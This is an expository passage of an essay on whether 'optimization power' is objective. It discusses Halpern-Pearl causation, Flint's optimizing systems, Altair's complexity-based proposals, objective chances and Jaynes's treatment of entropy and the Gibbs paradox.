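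Roughly, an event C is an actual cause of E if both happened and E would have depended on C under some setting of the other variables. Changing those variables must not prevent E as long as C still happens. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary, so the combination of lighting a match and sneezing doesn't count as the cause of a fire.

Halpern and Pearl apply this to two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Each match is a cause of the fire whether the fire needs both or only one. The same is true of A's and B's books. When either book is enough, we can suppose B's is absent, and the town's decision then depends on A's.

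This definition gives only a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern add degrees in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to other things needed before the result depends on that cause. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote already matters and has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that these degrees qualitatively match how people assign responsibility.

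The three methods give these results for each cause of the 20-bit outcome:

| Causes | Removal score | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both necessary | 20 bits | 10 bits | 1 |
| Three, all necessary | 20 bits | 6.7 bits | 1 |
| Two, either enough | 0 bits | 10 bits | 1/2 |
| Three, any one enough | 0 bits | 6.7 bits | 1/3 |

Degrees of responsibility keep the correct part of the reply about the chain. Every necessary link has a degree of 1, however many links there are, so listing the printer doesn't reduce A's degree. A redundant cause still gets some credit. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that Chockler and Halpern designed their degree to be comparable across models, whereas a Shapley-based value compares the participants within a single model.

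The disadvantage is that the degree ignores how many others were also necessary. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, though the second may feel less responsible. If we divide the credit for the second result among the 100 winning voters, the Shapley value gives each 1/100.

Their degree also depends on how we model the situation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a degree of 1/2. If we add variables for whose rock hits, Billy's throw is no longer a cause, and Suzy's has a degree of 1 because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. But this means imagining a case where Suzy doesn't throw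 and Billy's accurate throw still misses. If we rule out that case as unreasonable, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. The same could happen with the two books if A's reached the town first and everyone was already persuaded when B's arrived.

Halpern and Pearl also have to decide what to treat as background. Only things whose values the equations determine can be causes, so oxygen can't be a cause of a forest fire if they treat it as background. But they might include it when studying fires on Mount Everest. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concluded that the equations were not enough and added assumptions about what normally happens.

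Halpern changed the definition again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, when either book is enough, each is only part of a cause made up of both. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that it is useful.

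### Probability or causal modelling?

Mini thought that probability made optimization subjective, but probability doesn't cause the problem of dividing credit. The problem remains if we replace the bits with a yes or no. Removing one person changes the result if both are necessary, but not if either is enough alone. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, and their definition of an actual cause doesn't use probabilities.

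Probability still determines the number of bits to divide, and it can affect the division when a cause is only partly effective. Suppose B's work does nothing without A's book, but A's book alone would have raised the town's chance of adopting the custom to 1 in 32. That increase counts as 15 bits, so the Shapley shares are 17.5 bits for A and 2.5 for B. Someone who thinks A's book would have raised the chance only to 1 in 1,024 will give A 15 bits and B 5.

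Chockler and Halpern separate this sort of uncertainty from responsibility by defining blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. For example, if only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none of them knows who, the one who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

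The choice of which causes to list is different, because more information doesn't settle it. Two people could know everything about the town and agree on every probability, yet one could give A 10 bits and the other 6.7 because only the second listed the printer. They would agree on A's share if they used the same list and agreed on what would have happened without each person on it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers this kind of dependence on a model a feature of the approach, since it leads people to argue about which model better represents what they want to understand.

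## Definitions meant to need no observer

Someone has to choose a baseline for Yudkowsky's formula, and also a list of causes if its bits are to be divided among them. Several writers have looked for definitions that leave less to choose, based on how a system responds to disturbances, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, or the objective chances.

### Systems that converge

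Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) begins with a short program that finds the square root of two. The program stores an estimate, x, and keeps adjusting it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If you overwrite x while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this. Flint thinks a team of builders living on a closed site with food, materials and a blueprint is similar. If you remove a wall during the night, they will put up another one the next day.

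He calls both optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. This definition doesn't include probability or anyone's expectations. It also treats the builders and the house as one system, so we don't have to imagine the site without the builders.

A reviewer of the essay noticed that the part about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance just puts the system in a different configuration, and if that is still inside the basin, the system will reach the target from there. What remains is close to a standard idea in mathematics, the attractor of a dynamical system, as Flint acknowledges. (A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule.)

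Flint applies his test to several examples:

| System | What happens after a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | It still rolls to the bottom | Yes |
| Growing tree | It keeps growing, even from a stump | Yes |
| Satellite | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Bottle of water with its cap on | A molecule placed outside stays outside | No |
| Moving billiard balls | They stop in a different arrangement | No |

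Daniel Filan offered the bottle cap as a counterexample to some earlier definitions. A cap keeps water in a much smaller space than the water could otherwise occupy. Suppose that without the cap, each of the 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in a small bottle would have an even chance of ending up outside. If we rank "all the water is inside" highest, the cap scores about 10<sup>25</sup> bits on Yudkowsky's formula. The cap fails Flint's test because the water was in the bottle to begin with, so the basin is no larger than the target and nothing converges.

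The tree illustrates that an optimizing system may have no part that does the optimizing. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors but isn't at work where this one is growing. The tree's DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell. Filan had also asked whether a person's liver optimizes for money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replied that this is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would presumably say the same about the Bible and its authors, and ask only whether the whole system of writers, books and readers converges on anything.

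Mini's asteroid is clearly not an optimizing system under Flint's test. Suppose something changes its speed by 5 centimetres a second ten years before it would hit the Earth. Multiplying that change by ten years gives a displacement of about 16,000 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's diameter, and the asteroid has no tendency to correct its course. The astronomer who foresaw the impact and the person who knew only the base rate should both accept this result, because the test doesn't use their probabilities.

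The checkers program that never loses passes the test, because it wins or draws whatever legal moves its opponent makes. Our certainty of this in advance reduced the program's score to zero when we used predictive probabilities, but it doesn't count against the program here. Tesla and SpaceX pass if they would have succeeded despite other setbacks, whether or not anybody foresaw their success. SpaceX reached orbit on its fourth launch after the first three failed. This is some evidence that it would have recovered from other setbacks too, but we can't tell from one recovery how wide the basin was.

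People can also be wrong about a basin. Flint takes the program's basin to include every number the computer can store. But his published code converges to −√2 if you overwrite the estimate with −1, stops immediately if you overwrite it with 0, and diverges if you overwrite it with 30. The numbers that reliably lead to √2 range from just above 0 to about 15.9. Anyone can check this by running the code, and their expectations don't affect the result.

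Many things that we wouldn't normally call optimizers pass the test. The reviewer complained that it covers bacteria spreading an infection and a runaway warming of the climate. *Defining optimization* accepts this and calls simple attractors "boring" optimization. Flint's further test, retargetability, separates the ball from more interesting systems. If a robot is pushing a ball to the bottom of a valley, changing one sign in its code might make it push the ball to the top instead. No microscopic change will make an unassisted ball go to the top. Retargetability captures some of the difference between a chess program and an asteroid that bits could not, and it is a fact about how the two things work.

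### Boundaries, disturbances and sizes

Some of Flint's verdicts depend on how we describe the system. His billiard balls stop in a different arrangement if you move one of them, so he concludes that they have no target. But if we describe the balls by their speeds as well as their positions, the states in which every ball has stopped are a tiny fraction of the possible states, and the balls reach one of them however you disturb them. This is as good a target as the tree's, since Flint doesn't require the tree to end up with particular branches.

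The verdict on the satellite depends on how long we wait. Over a week, a satellite that you push stays in its new orbit. Over several decades, air resistance brings satellites down from a wide range of low orbits, so they converge much as balls do in a valley. (Elsewhere in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths. That contradicts his own verdict, which is right for a satellite that nothing slows down.)

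We also have to choose where the system ends. Flint imagines sealing his tree in a cube 100 metres across. Without light, the tree would die. He later suggests that we could assume an external source of power, or ask only whether a system reaches its target by some time T. With sunlight, the tree would reach its target within 50 years. After 10,000 years, the original tree would be dead even with sunlight.

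Choosing the disturbances is harder. Flint considers a ball with a robot more robust than a ball alone, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But he also points out that the robot introduces many new ways to break the system, such as flipping a single bit in the robot's memory. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how much weight we give to barriers relative to flipped bits. Weighting disturbances by how likely they are would make the answer depend on a probability distribution again.

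Finally, calling the basin "broad" and the target "small" requires a measure of size. We can't measure size by counting configurations, because a line one centimetre long contains as many points as a line one metre long. As with the square tiles, the answer depends on what we measure. If balls released anywhere in a round crater with a radius of 100 metres end up within a metre of the centre, the target is a ten-thousandth of the basin by area (13.3 bits) but a hundredth by distance from the centre (6.6 bits). The balls converge by either measure, so the choice affects only how strongly they converge.

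Physics offers one natural measure of size. Classical mechanics describes a system by the positions and momenta of all its particles, so a set of states has a volume in the space of all possible positions and momenta. According to Liouville's theorem, that volume stays the same as the states evolve. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use this measure for the physics of computation. But Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed, and no closed system can converge on this measure, because the volume would have to shrink for all the states in a large basin to evolve into a smaller target.

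In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the reversibility of physical laws. If two starting states led to the same final state, we couldn't run the laws backwards to find out which one the system came from. So when balls from opposite sides of a valley both come to rest at the bottom, the heat they left in the ground and air must still carry some trace of the difference. The balls end up in the same state only if we track their positions and leave out the heat.

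Flint recognizes that a ball converges along some dimensions and not others. Somebody has to choose which dimensions to describe, and a complete description of a closed system would not show convergence. Once the dimensions are chosen, though, two people who disagree about whether the balls will reach the bottom can settle it by releasing some.

### Moving up an ordering

Altair separates whether a system is optimizing from how much it is optimizing. According to Altair, a system is optimizing if, over time, its state moves up an ordering of possible states. The ordering need not reflect anyone's preferences. For a space probe that lands in a crater and rolls to the bottom, states rank higher the closer the probe is to the bottom.

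*Order-theoretic optimization* explains that we need only two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time, to say that a system is optimizing. We usually need something more, such as a probability distribution, only to compare how strongly two systems optimize. Dovetail, a group working in agent foundations, similarly calls a system optimizing if its path goes up a given ordering, and uses a probability measure only to express the change in bits.

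When Baker compared Yudkowsky's measure to a bad definition of an atom, Altair replied that the formula measures optimization without defining it. He compared it to length, which tells us how much of an object there is, though we don't define an object as a thing that has length. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* still felt that length belonged to the territory, whereas Yudkowsky's measure was "much more map-shaped".

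That may be true of the amount. But the separation partly answers Mini's question about whether optimization is in the territory at all. Whether a probe has moved closer to the bottom of a crater doesn't depend on how surprised anyone is.

The disadvantage is that the definition excludes almost nothing, because we supply the ordering. Throughout its final approach, the asteroid optimizes if we rank states by how close it is to the Earth, and does the opposite if we rank them by how far away it is. Any system that never returns to an earlier state moves up some ordering, because we can rank its states after the fact by when they occur. When a reader suspected that a solar flare would qualify, Altair agreed that it probably would. He wanted to understand optimization in this broad sense before studying agents, which he considers a special kind of optimizer.

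Flint's and Altair's definitions therefore disagree about some cases. Flint counts the universe's drift toward disorder as at most an extremely weak kind of optimization, because nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target is almost as large as the basin. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a container of gas that becomes more mixed over time. If we rank mixed states above ordered ones, the gas optimizes in Altair's sense, because an ordering doesn't include the sizes of the target and the basin, which Flint's definition compares.

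It can also be unclear what counts as moving up. Altair imagines a rocket bringing samples back to Earth from another planet, and ranks states by whether the samples are safely home. Samples waiting in the rocket rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch, since neither set is on Earth, so the state doesn't move up for nearly the whole journey. Requiring instead that each state be at least as good as the one before would exclude a chess player who sacrifices her queen to win. Altair prefers to look only at how good the later state is, which still means deciding when to look.

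Measuring the amount of optimization requires more choices, and Altair accepts that "there's not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization". The probe's long roll to one particular spot is surprising only until we have a map of the crater. For the rocket, we could spread the probability over all the space between the two planets, over every outcome that releases the same energy as the fuel, or over the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site.

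### Falling complexity

Altair has also looked for a sign of optimization that doesn't require us to supply an ordering. His candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low complexity because "print a million zeros" is a short program. The first million binary digits of pi also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Nearly every string of a million random bits has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it has to contain essentially the whole string. To apply this to a physical state, we first encode the state as a string.

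A single state has a complexity even if no one assigns it a probability. An abstract in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) recommends complexity because it can measure disorder "without any recourse to probabilities".

The length of the shortest program does depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. But for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

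|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

Machine U can run any program written for machine V if we put an interpreter in front of it. So the shortest program that outputs the string x on U is longer than the shortest one on V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction. The interpreters don't depend on x, so the same limit on the gap applies however long x is.

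In the thread on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair wrote that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and that this is a fact about the world itself. He thought that a system is being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but added that he was still working through the mathematics. In his draft on detecting optimization, he imagines humans and aliens watching such a system and agreeing that something needs explaining. The draft also contains a note to write a section showing that complexity falls whenever a system optimizes by any computable criterion.

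We can supply part of that section. Suppose a system has N possible states and its target region is T. To describe a state in T, it is enough to describe T and then give the state's position in a list of T's members, so

K(x) ≤ K(T) + log<sub>2</sub>|T| + c

where |T| is the number of states in T. Nearly all of the N states have a complexity of at least about log<sub>2</sub> N. A system that starts in a typical state and ends in T therefore loses at least about log<sub>2</sub>(N/|T|) − K(T) bits. The first term is Yudkowsky's optimization power when all states are equally probable, and the second is the cost of stating the target.

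Suppose a librarian arranges 1,000 shuffled books alphabetically. There are 1,000! possible orders, so this counts as 8,529 bits of optimization, and the complexity of the arrangement falls by nearly as much because "alphabetical" is a short description. If the librarian instead wanted one particular haphazard order, stating the target would take about 8,529 bits, and we would have no reason to expect the complexity to fall. Requiring a fall in complexity therefore excludes most targets copied from the final order, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's test of whether mentioning goals shortens a message.

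Some work also supports the idea that real targets are simple. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the best solutions to a problem are more likely to have low complexity, at least in some circumstances.

But this reasoning depends on the system starting in a typical state, and many optimizers start in a very simple one. Suppose a novel has 600,000 characters and good compression reduces it to 2 bits per character. Random typing on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space takes about 4.75 bits per character.

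| What is on the pages | Approximate complexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A few hundred bits |
| A finished novel | 1.2 million bits |
| Random typing of the same length | 2.9 million bits |

If a fall in complexity marks optimization, then erasing a novel counts as optimization and writing one doesn't, because writing it on blank pages raises their complexity by about 1.2 million bits. Shuffling a new pack of cards doesn't count either, even though the dealer does it deliberately, because it raises the pack's complexity by up to 226 bits.

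One defence is that the novel is much simpler than random typing. It is, but the pages never contained random typing, so making this comparison means choosing a baseline. Another defence is to include the novelist in the system. If the whole novel is already in her head, writing it down hardly changes the complexity of her head and the pages together, since the pages only repeat it. This removes the increase in complexity but does not produce a decrease.

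*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* studies a kind of complexity found between blankness and noise, using a simple model of cream mixing into coffee. The liquids look simple when separate and when fully mixed, but complicated in between. The paper measures this "apparent complexity" by blurring the picture and taking the Kolmogorov complexity of the result. But nothing steers the cream toward the complicated stage. How much detail survives also depends on the blur, and one coarse enough to turn random typing into an even grey would do the same to a novel.

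Complexity has the same problem as convergence when we apply it to a complete closed system. *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, points out that we can specify the state of a deterministic system by giving its initial state and the number of steps it has run for. Stating a number up to a billion takes about 30 bits, so in a billion steps the complexity can rise by only about 30 bits, plus a constant for the laws. If the laws are reversible, it can't fall by much more than that either, so the complexity would barely change even if builders put up a whole city inside the system.

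To get a useful answer, we have to measure only part of the system or describe it less precisely. Ebtekar and Hutter divide the possible states into cells and measure the complexity of the cell the system is in. They require that, once the present cell is known, earlier cells don't help predict later ones. This rules out many arbitrary divisions, but which divisions meet the requirement, even approximately, is in general an open problem.

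### Where the complexity goes

If the total complexity can't fall, an optimizer can simplify one part of the world only by accounting for that part's complexity somewhere else. Daniel C distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose a wall has 100 switches, set on or off in no pattern, so that describing their settings takes about 100 bits, and a machine turns them all off.

1. The machine could force every switch down without checking it. The heat this releases into the surroundings then carries away the information about the arrangement.
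2. It could first record the position of each switch. The wall becomes simple, but the machine's memory now contains the 100 bits.
3. Its memory might already contain a copy of the arrangement, which it could use to find the switches that are on. The wall and the memory together took 100 bits to describe beforehand, because they matched, and they take 100 bits afterwards.

In the third case, the memory and the wall have 100 bits of algorithmic mutual information, calculated as K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y) = 100 + 100 − 100. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity depends only on the two arrangements, not on a probability distribution. Daniel C argues that a machine's capacity to optimize is objective in the same way, because how much unused memory it has and how far it could compress what is already there don't depend on an observer's beliefs.

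This is a good reply to the view that everything about optimization must be relative to somebody's expectations. But it concerns what an optimizer needs to simplify something, and simplifying is only one way to optimize. It also starts by dividing the world into an agent, the thing the agent acts on and the rest of the environment, a division Flint was trying to avoid.

### How large is the constant?

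The choice of reference machine makes little difference for large objects. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers so different that an interpreter between them would take up 12 gibibytes, or about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. Melting 10 grams of ice raises its entropy by about 10<sup>24</sup> bits, so the figures calculated with these two computers would still agree to within one part in ten trillion.

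For small systems, the constant can be large enough to change which state counts as simpler. In most languages, thirty heads in a row have a shorter description than an ordinary jumble of 30 flips, but the difference can hardly be more than 30 bits, and practical interpreters are much longer than that. We could design a language in which a one-bit program prints a jumble of our choice. We can record any legal chess position in fewer than 200 bits, so an interpreter of 1,000 bits could reverse the ranking of any two positions. The choice of language can therefore determine whether complexity falls during a chess game, even if it makes no difference for a melting or freezing ice cube.

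Ebtekar and Hutter would exclude languages like the one with the favourite jumble. They imagine a computer with a microscopic control head, too small to hold much hidden data, and suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They hope to make this argument rigorous later. Even then, it might not exclude a language that hides only 30 bits, because that is so little data.

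These definitions are also hard to apply, because no program can calculate the complexity of every string. Finding a short program for a state gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there might always be a shorter one. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) describes defining disorder without relying on missing knowledge as appealing, but says that in practice we need more conventional definitions. Altair's proposal is unfinished. His follow-up, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, raises the question of how to apply complexity to a system that changes over time, but ends after discussing which orderings have a lowest element.

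### A baseline made from programs

In 2008, a commenter proposed using a Solomonoff prior with a "simple" reference machine in Yudkowsky's formula. This prior gives each string the probability that a randomly written program would print it. A program of n bits contributes 2<sup>−n</sup> to the probability of the string it prints, so a string x with complexity K(x) has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>, and simple strings are the most probable.

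This definition treats simplicity in nearly the opposite way to Altair's proposal. An optimizer that reaches a simple state gets a low score, because a random program could easily have produced that state. If a 50-bit program can print 10 million identical bits, printing them scores at most about 50 bits, compared with 9,999,999 when all strings are equally likely. A pleasant song probably needs a longer program and would then score higher, as Toby thought it should. A good novel could score up to about 1.2 million bits if no short program prints an equally good or better one, while a blank page scores almost nothing.

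The Solomonoff prior works less well for the librarian. Putting the books in alphabetical order counts as perhaps only a few dozen bits of optimization, because the prior doesn't depend on the fact that they started in a heap. It also gives a taco the same probability in Berkeley and in the desert, unless we add a description of the surroundings, and then we have to decide how much to include.

The prior is still a baseline distribution, but everybody could share it. Two people who use different machines will get scores that differ by at most a constant, which matters a great deal for a game of chess, though little for a novel. The commenter tried to limit the difference by asking for a simple machine, but measuring how simple a machine is also requires a reference machine.

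### Objective chances

The most direct reply to Mini would be to replace subjective probabilities with objective chances, if there are any. This would work perfectly in some cases. Suppose a lamp will change colour at midnight, and a radioactive source will select the new colour from 1,024 equally likely options. You want blue, so you disconnect the source and set the lamp to blue. Without you, blue would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance, so you score 10 bits. If radioactive decay is undetermined, even an observer who knew everything about the world beforehand would agree on that score.

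No such lamp exists in a deterministic world, because the laws and the exact state of the world at noon would determine the colour at midnight. Every colour would have a chance of 0 or 1, so you could score only zero or infinity, as with the fully informed observer.

A deterministic world can still contain something that behaves like a graded chance. For example, a process can start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it, dropping any whole number. Each step counts as heads if the number is below one half and tails otherwise. The starting number determines the entire sequence. But if the starting numbers are spread evenly, half of those that produce any given sequence give heads at the next step, as with a fair coin. One in 1.07 billion starting numbers gives heads on all of the first thirty steps, which is 30 bits of improbability. Ebtekar and Hutter describe reversible systems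 of a similar kind, in which only the initial state is random but the sequence of cells imitates a random process.

These frequencies depend little on how we spread the starting numbers. If we favour larger numbers, making each number's density proportional to its size, only 25 percent give heads at the first step, but 49.95 percent give heads at the tenth. Two people with different beliefs about the starting number will therefore agree almost exactly about later steps, as long as neither belief is concentrated on a few values. This may be why the odds at a roulette table seem to be a property of the wheel. But someone who knows the exact starting number can still predict every step, so the frequencies describe a range of starting points rather than the one that occurred.

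If the world is not deterministic, objective chances can lie between 0 and 1, but we still have to specify which chances the formula uses. Just before a game, the checkers program may have an objective chance of nearly 1 of not losing. Using that chance would give the program a score of almost zero, as using our own predictions did. Even with objective probabilities, we need to decide what takes the program's place in the baseline.

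Chances also change over time. When the solar system was young, the chance that this asteroid would hit the Earth in this particular year may have been tiny. Ten years before the impact, it was close to 1. Anyone who uses chances has to choose a time at which to evaluate them, and for the asteroid this choice has the same effect as choosing between the uninformed observer and the astronomer.

The objective chances could also be extremely small. Suppose a robot picks up a sock in a room that nobody would otherwise have entered. Without the robot, the sock could still rise if the random motion of molecules in the floor threw it upward. For a 20-gram sock and a height of one metre, the probability of this is about 2<sup>−70,000,000,000,000,000,000</sup>, so the robot would score 70 billion billion bits. The earlier, more sensible scores came from ordinary possibilities such as visitors and draughts,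 which have moderate objective chances only if tiny undetermined events can grow into large ones in the time available. That may happen with the weather over several weeks, but it is much less likely to decide whether a housekeeper comes this afternoon.

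## Whether a property relative to a model can be real

No version of Yudkowsky's measure gives a number of bits until somebody has supplied a baseline. In *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, Mini suspected that this sort of dependence makes optimization an artifact of the map. We can write out his reasoning as an argument:

1. How much something optimizes depends on a probability.
2. Probabilities belong to the map.
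3. Anything that depends on something in the map also belongs to the map.
4. Therefore, how much something optimizes belongs to the map.

Altair avoids part of this by defining optimization as movement up an ordering and using probability only to measure the amount. But the argument is about the amount, so we can accept that it depends on a probability. Whether the rest of the argument works depends on which of the three senses of "subjective" we mean when we say that something belongs to the map.

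If we mean that it is a matter of taste, the second premise is false, because probabilities are not tastes.

If we mean that it depends on someone's information, the second premise is true of degrees of belief, but the third is false. Suppose Ann thought on Monday that rain was 30 percent likely. A quantity calculated from that probability has the same value for Ann and for a neighbour who has seen the radar and is sure it will rain.

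If "subjective" means relative to a stated reference, then optimization is subjective, but it can still be real, just as a mountain has a real height even though we measure it from sea level.

Mini's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. The number of bits something optimized is undefined until we specify which probabilities to use, just as a mountain has no particular height until we specify what we are measuring from. Bits of optimization might still be much less useful than the quantities we normally call real.

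### Atoms and lengths

Baker expresses this worry well by comparing this way of defining optimization to defining an atom by what it helps us predict. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he also asked how such a definition would tell us which parts of the world are atoms. We would have to replace different sections of the world with random noise and find the smallest section whose replacement reduces the probability that "an atom is happening" to zero.

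This is a poor definition because we could apply it perfectly without learning anything about what atoms are like, even that they have a nucleus. Another commenter similarly criticized Yudkowsky's measure as "behaviorist" because it depends only on which state the world reaches and how highly that state ranks, not on how the world got there.

Both complaints are accurate, but some respectable scientific concepts work the same way. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Chemists measure how good a catalyst is by comparing the reaction with and without it. The platinum in a car's exhaust system and the enzymes in your stomach are both catalysts, but they work quite differently, and the definition doesn't describe either mechanism. Optimization may be a similar concept, since a chess player and natural selection also have little in common internally.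 Baker's comparison shows that the measure can't explain how optimizers work, but it doesn't show that optimization is imaginary.

Length also depends on a reference, though the commenter who found the measure "map-shaped" contrasted it with length, which seemed to belong to the territory. To state a length, we have to choose a unit and, according to special relativity, a frame of reference. A metre stick that flies past you lengthwise at 60 percent of the speed of light is 80 centimetres long in your frame. Physicists don't conclude that length is subjective, because they have an exact rule for converting one observer's measurements into another's.

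### Two kinds of argon

Physicists have had nearly the same dispute about entropy. Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the volume of the microstates (exact positions and velocities of every particle) that fit a large-scale description, such as a temperature and a pressure. Like optimization power, entropy is the logarithm of the size of a set that somebody has to specify.

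Yudkowsky drew this connection in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He imagined a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and you don't know which way it is set. If you force it into the safe position, the second law of thermodynamics requires you to dump one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, so total physical entropy doesn't fall. But you care about the switch and not the photon, so the world has become more ordered relative to your preferences. He added that if we cared equally about all variables, the second law would make optimization impossible.

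The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probabilities express incomplete information and that entropy depends on what we choose to describe. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) discusses a box with a diaphragm across the middle and equal amounts of gas on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different and we remove the diaphragm, they mix and the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. For one mole, that is 5.76 joules per kelvin, or one bit per molecule. The increase is the same however similar the two gases are, but it is zero if they are the same gas.

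Jaynes then supposed that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. All the argon on the left of the diaphragm happens to be A1, and all the argon on the right happens to be A2. A physicist today removes the diaphragm, notices no change and says that the entropy has not risen, which agrees with every measurement he can make. A physicist in the next century, who has Whifnium, says that the entropy has risen by 5.76 joules per kelvin, even if every atom follows exactly the same path.

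She can show that her figure for the entropy increase is real by extracting work. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through but blocks A1, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands from half the box into the whole of it, doing 864 joules of work at 300 kelvin. A piston made of Whafnium, another new element, lets A1 through but blocks A2, and provides 864 joules more. The total of about 1,729 joules equals the temperature multiplied by her entropy increase, and is enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight more than 17 metres.

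If today's physicist watches this, he will see heat flow in from the surroundings and turn entirely into work, while the argon appears unchanged at the end. To him this violates the second law. According to her, the argon has gained exactly as much entropy as the surroundings have lost. Jaynes added that a third physicist could fool them both if A2 were itself a mixture of two gases.

Jaynes concluded that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate "without either being in error". He had already made this point in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), using a crystal of Rochelle salt as an example. We might control the crystal's temperature and pressure in one experiment, and its temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. We can't say what its entropy is until we have listed the variables. McGlynn (2025) still recommends Jaynes's treatment of the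 Gibbs paradox as logically consistent.

Some critics said that connecting entropy with information would make entropy subjective and therefore irrelevant to experiments. Jaynes replied that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, though it depends on how much you know about the behaviour of fish.

This is a good reply, but in the argon example the pistons matter more than anyone's beliefs. If someone today made a piston out of Whifnium by mistake, thinking it was steel, A1 would still push it. Someone who knew all about A1 and A2 but had no Whifnium or Whafnium would get no work from the mixing. Jaynes wrote that the later physicist's greater knowledge is due to her greater control over the gas.

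Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, treats entropy as relative to how a second physical system interacts with the gas, without reference to an observer's knowledge. If that system responds only to certain large-scale variables, the thermodynamics of those variables objectively describes how the two interact. A steel piston and a Whifnium piston respond to different variables, whether or not anyone understands the difference.

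We can interpret many of the baselines for optimization in the same way. For example, "a goalkeeper who dives in a random direction" describes a physical replacement for the actual goalkeeper. Once we have chosen the replacement, the number of shots it would save doesn't depend on us.

### Why ice melts

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that physics had not properly resolved this problem either. If large-scale states reflect our uncertainty, as Jaynes held, then it seems to follow that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them. That seems wrong, and it would be just as wrong to say that a robot tidies a room by surprising us.

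Our uncertainty does not make ice melt. When 10 grams of ice melt in a room at 20°C, the ice gains about 12.2 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room loses about 11.4. The total rises because vastly more microstates fit the description "water in a slightly cooler room" than fit "ice in a slightly warmer room". In a freezer at −18°C, melting would lower the total entropy, so the ice stays frozen however little we know about it.

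Uncertainty doesn't have to increase when ice melts. The Gibbs entropy, −k∫ρ log ρ, is one measure of uncertainty, where ρ is a probability distribution over microstates. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) points out that this quantity never changes in an isolated system if ρ evolves according to the laws of motion. Someone who could do all the calculations would be no more uncertain about a sealed box of ice and warm air after an hour than at the start, even though the ice had melted.

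(Altair's reply to the commenter was to measure disorder by complexity, which doesn't depend on anyone's uncertainty.)

Goldstein and colleagues go further and deny that thermodynamic entropy measures an observer's ignorance. They argue that a system has a definite microstate even if nobody knows it, but does not "have a ρ" (a probability distribution over microstates). Suppose a timer had an even chance of switching on a heater and melting 10 grams of ice in a sealed box, and we haven't looked inside. The entropy calculated from our beliefs is about halfway between the value for ice and the value for water, but the box contains one or the other, and neither has that entropy.

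They prefer Boltzmann's entropy, which is based on the set of microstates that look the same as the actual one on a large scale. They admit that "look the same" has no unique definition, but suggest that this matters less as the number of particles grows. That is true for some choices, such as whether to record temperatures to a tenth or a hundredth of a degree. But recognizing two kinds of argon changes the entropy of mixing by one bit per molecule, so the disagreement grows in proportion to the amount of gas. Even Boltzmann's entropy is therefore relative to a list of variables, although it isn't relative to anybody's confidence.

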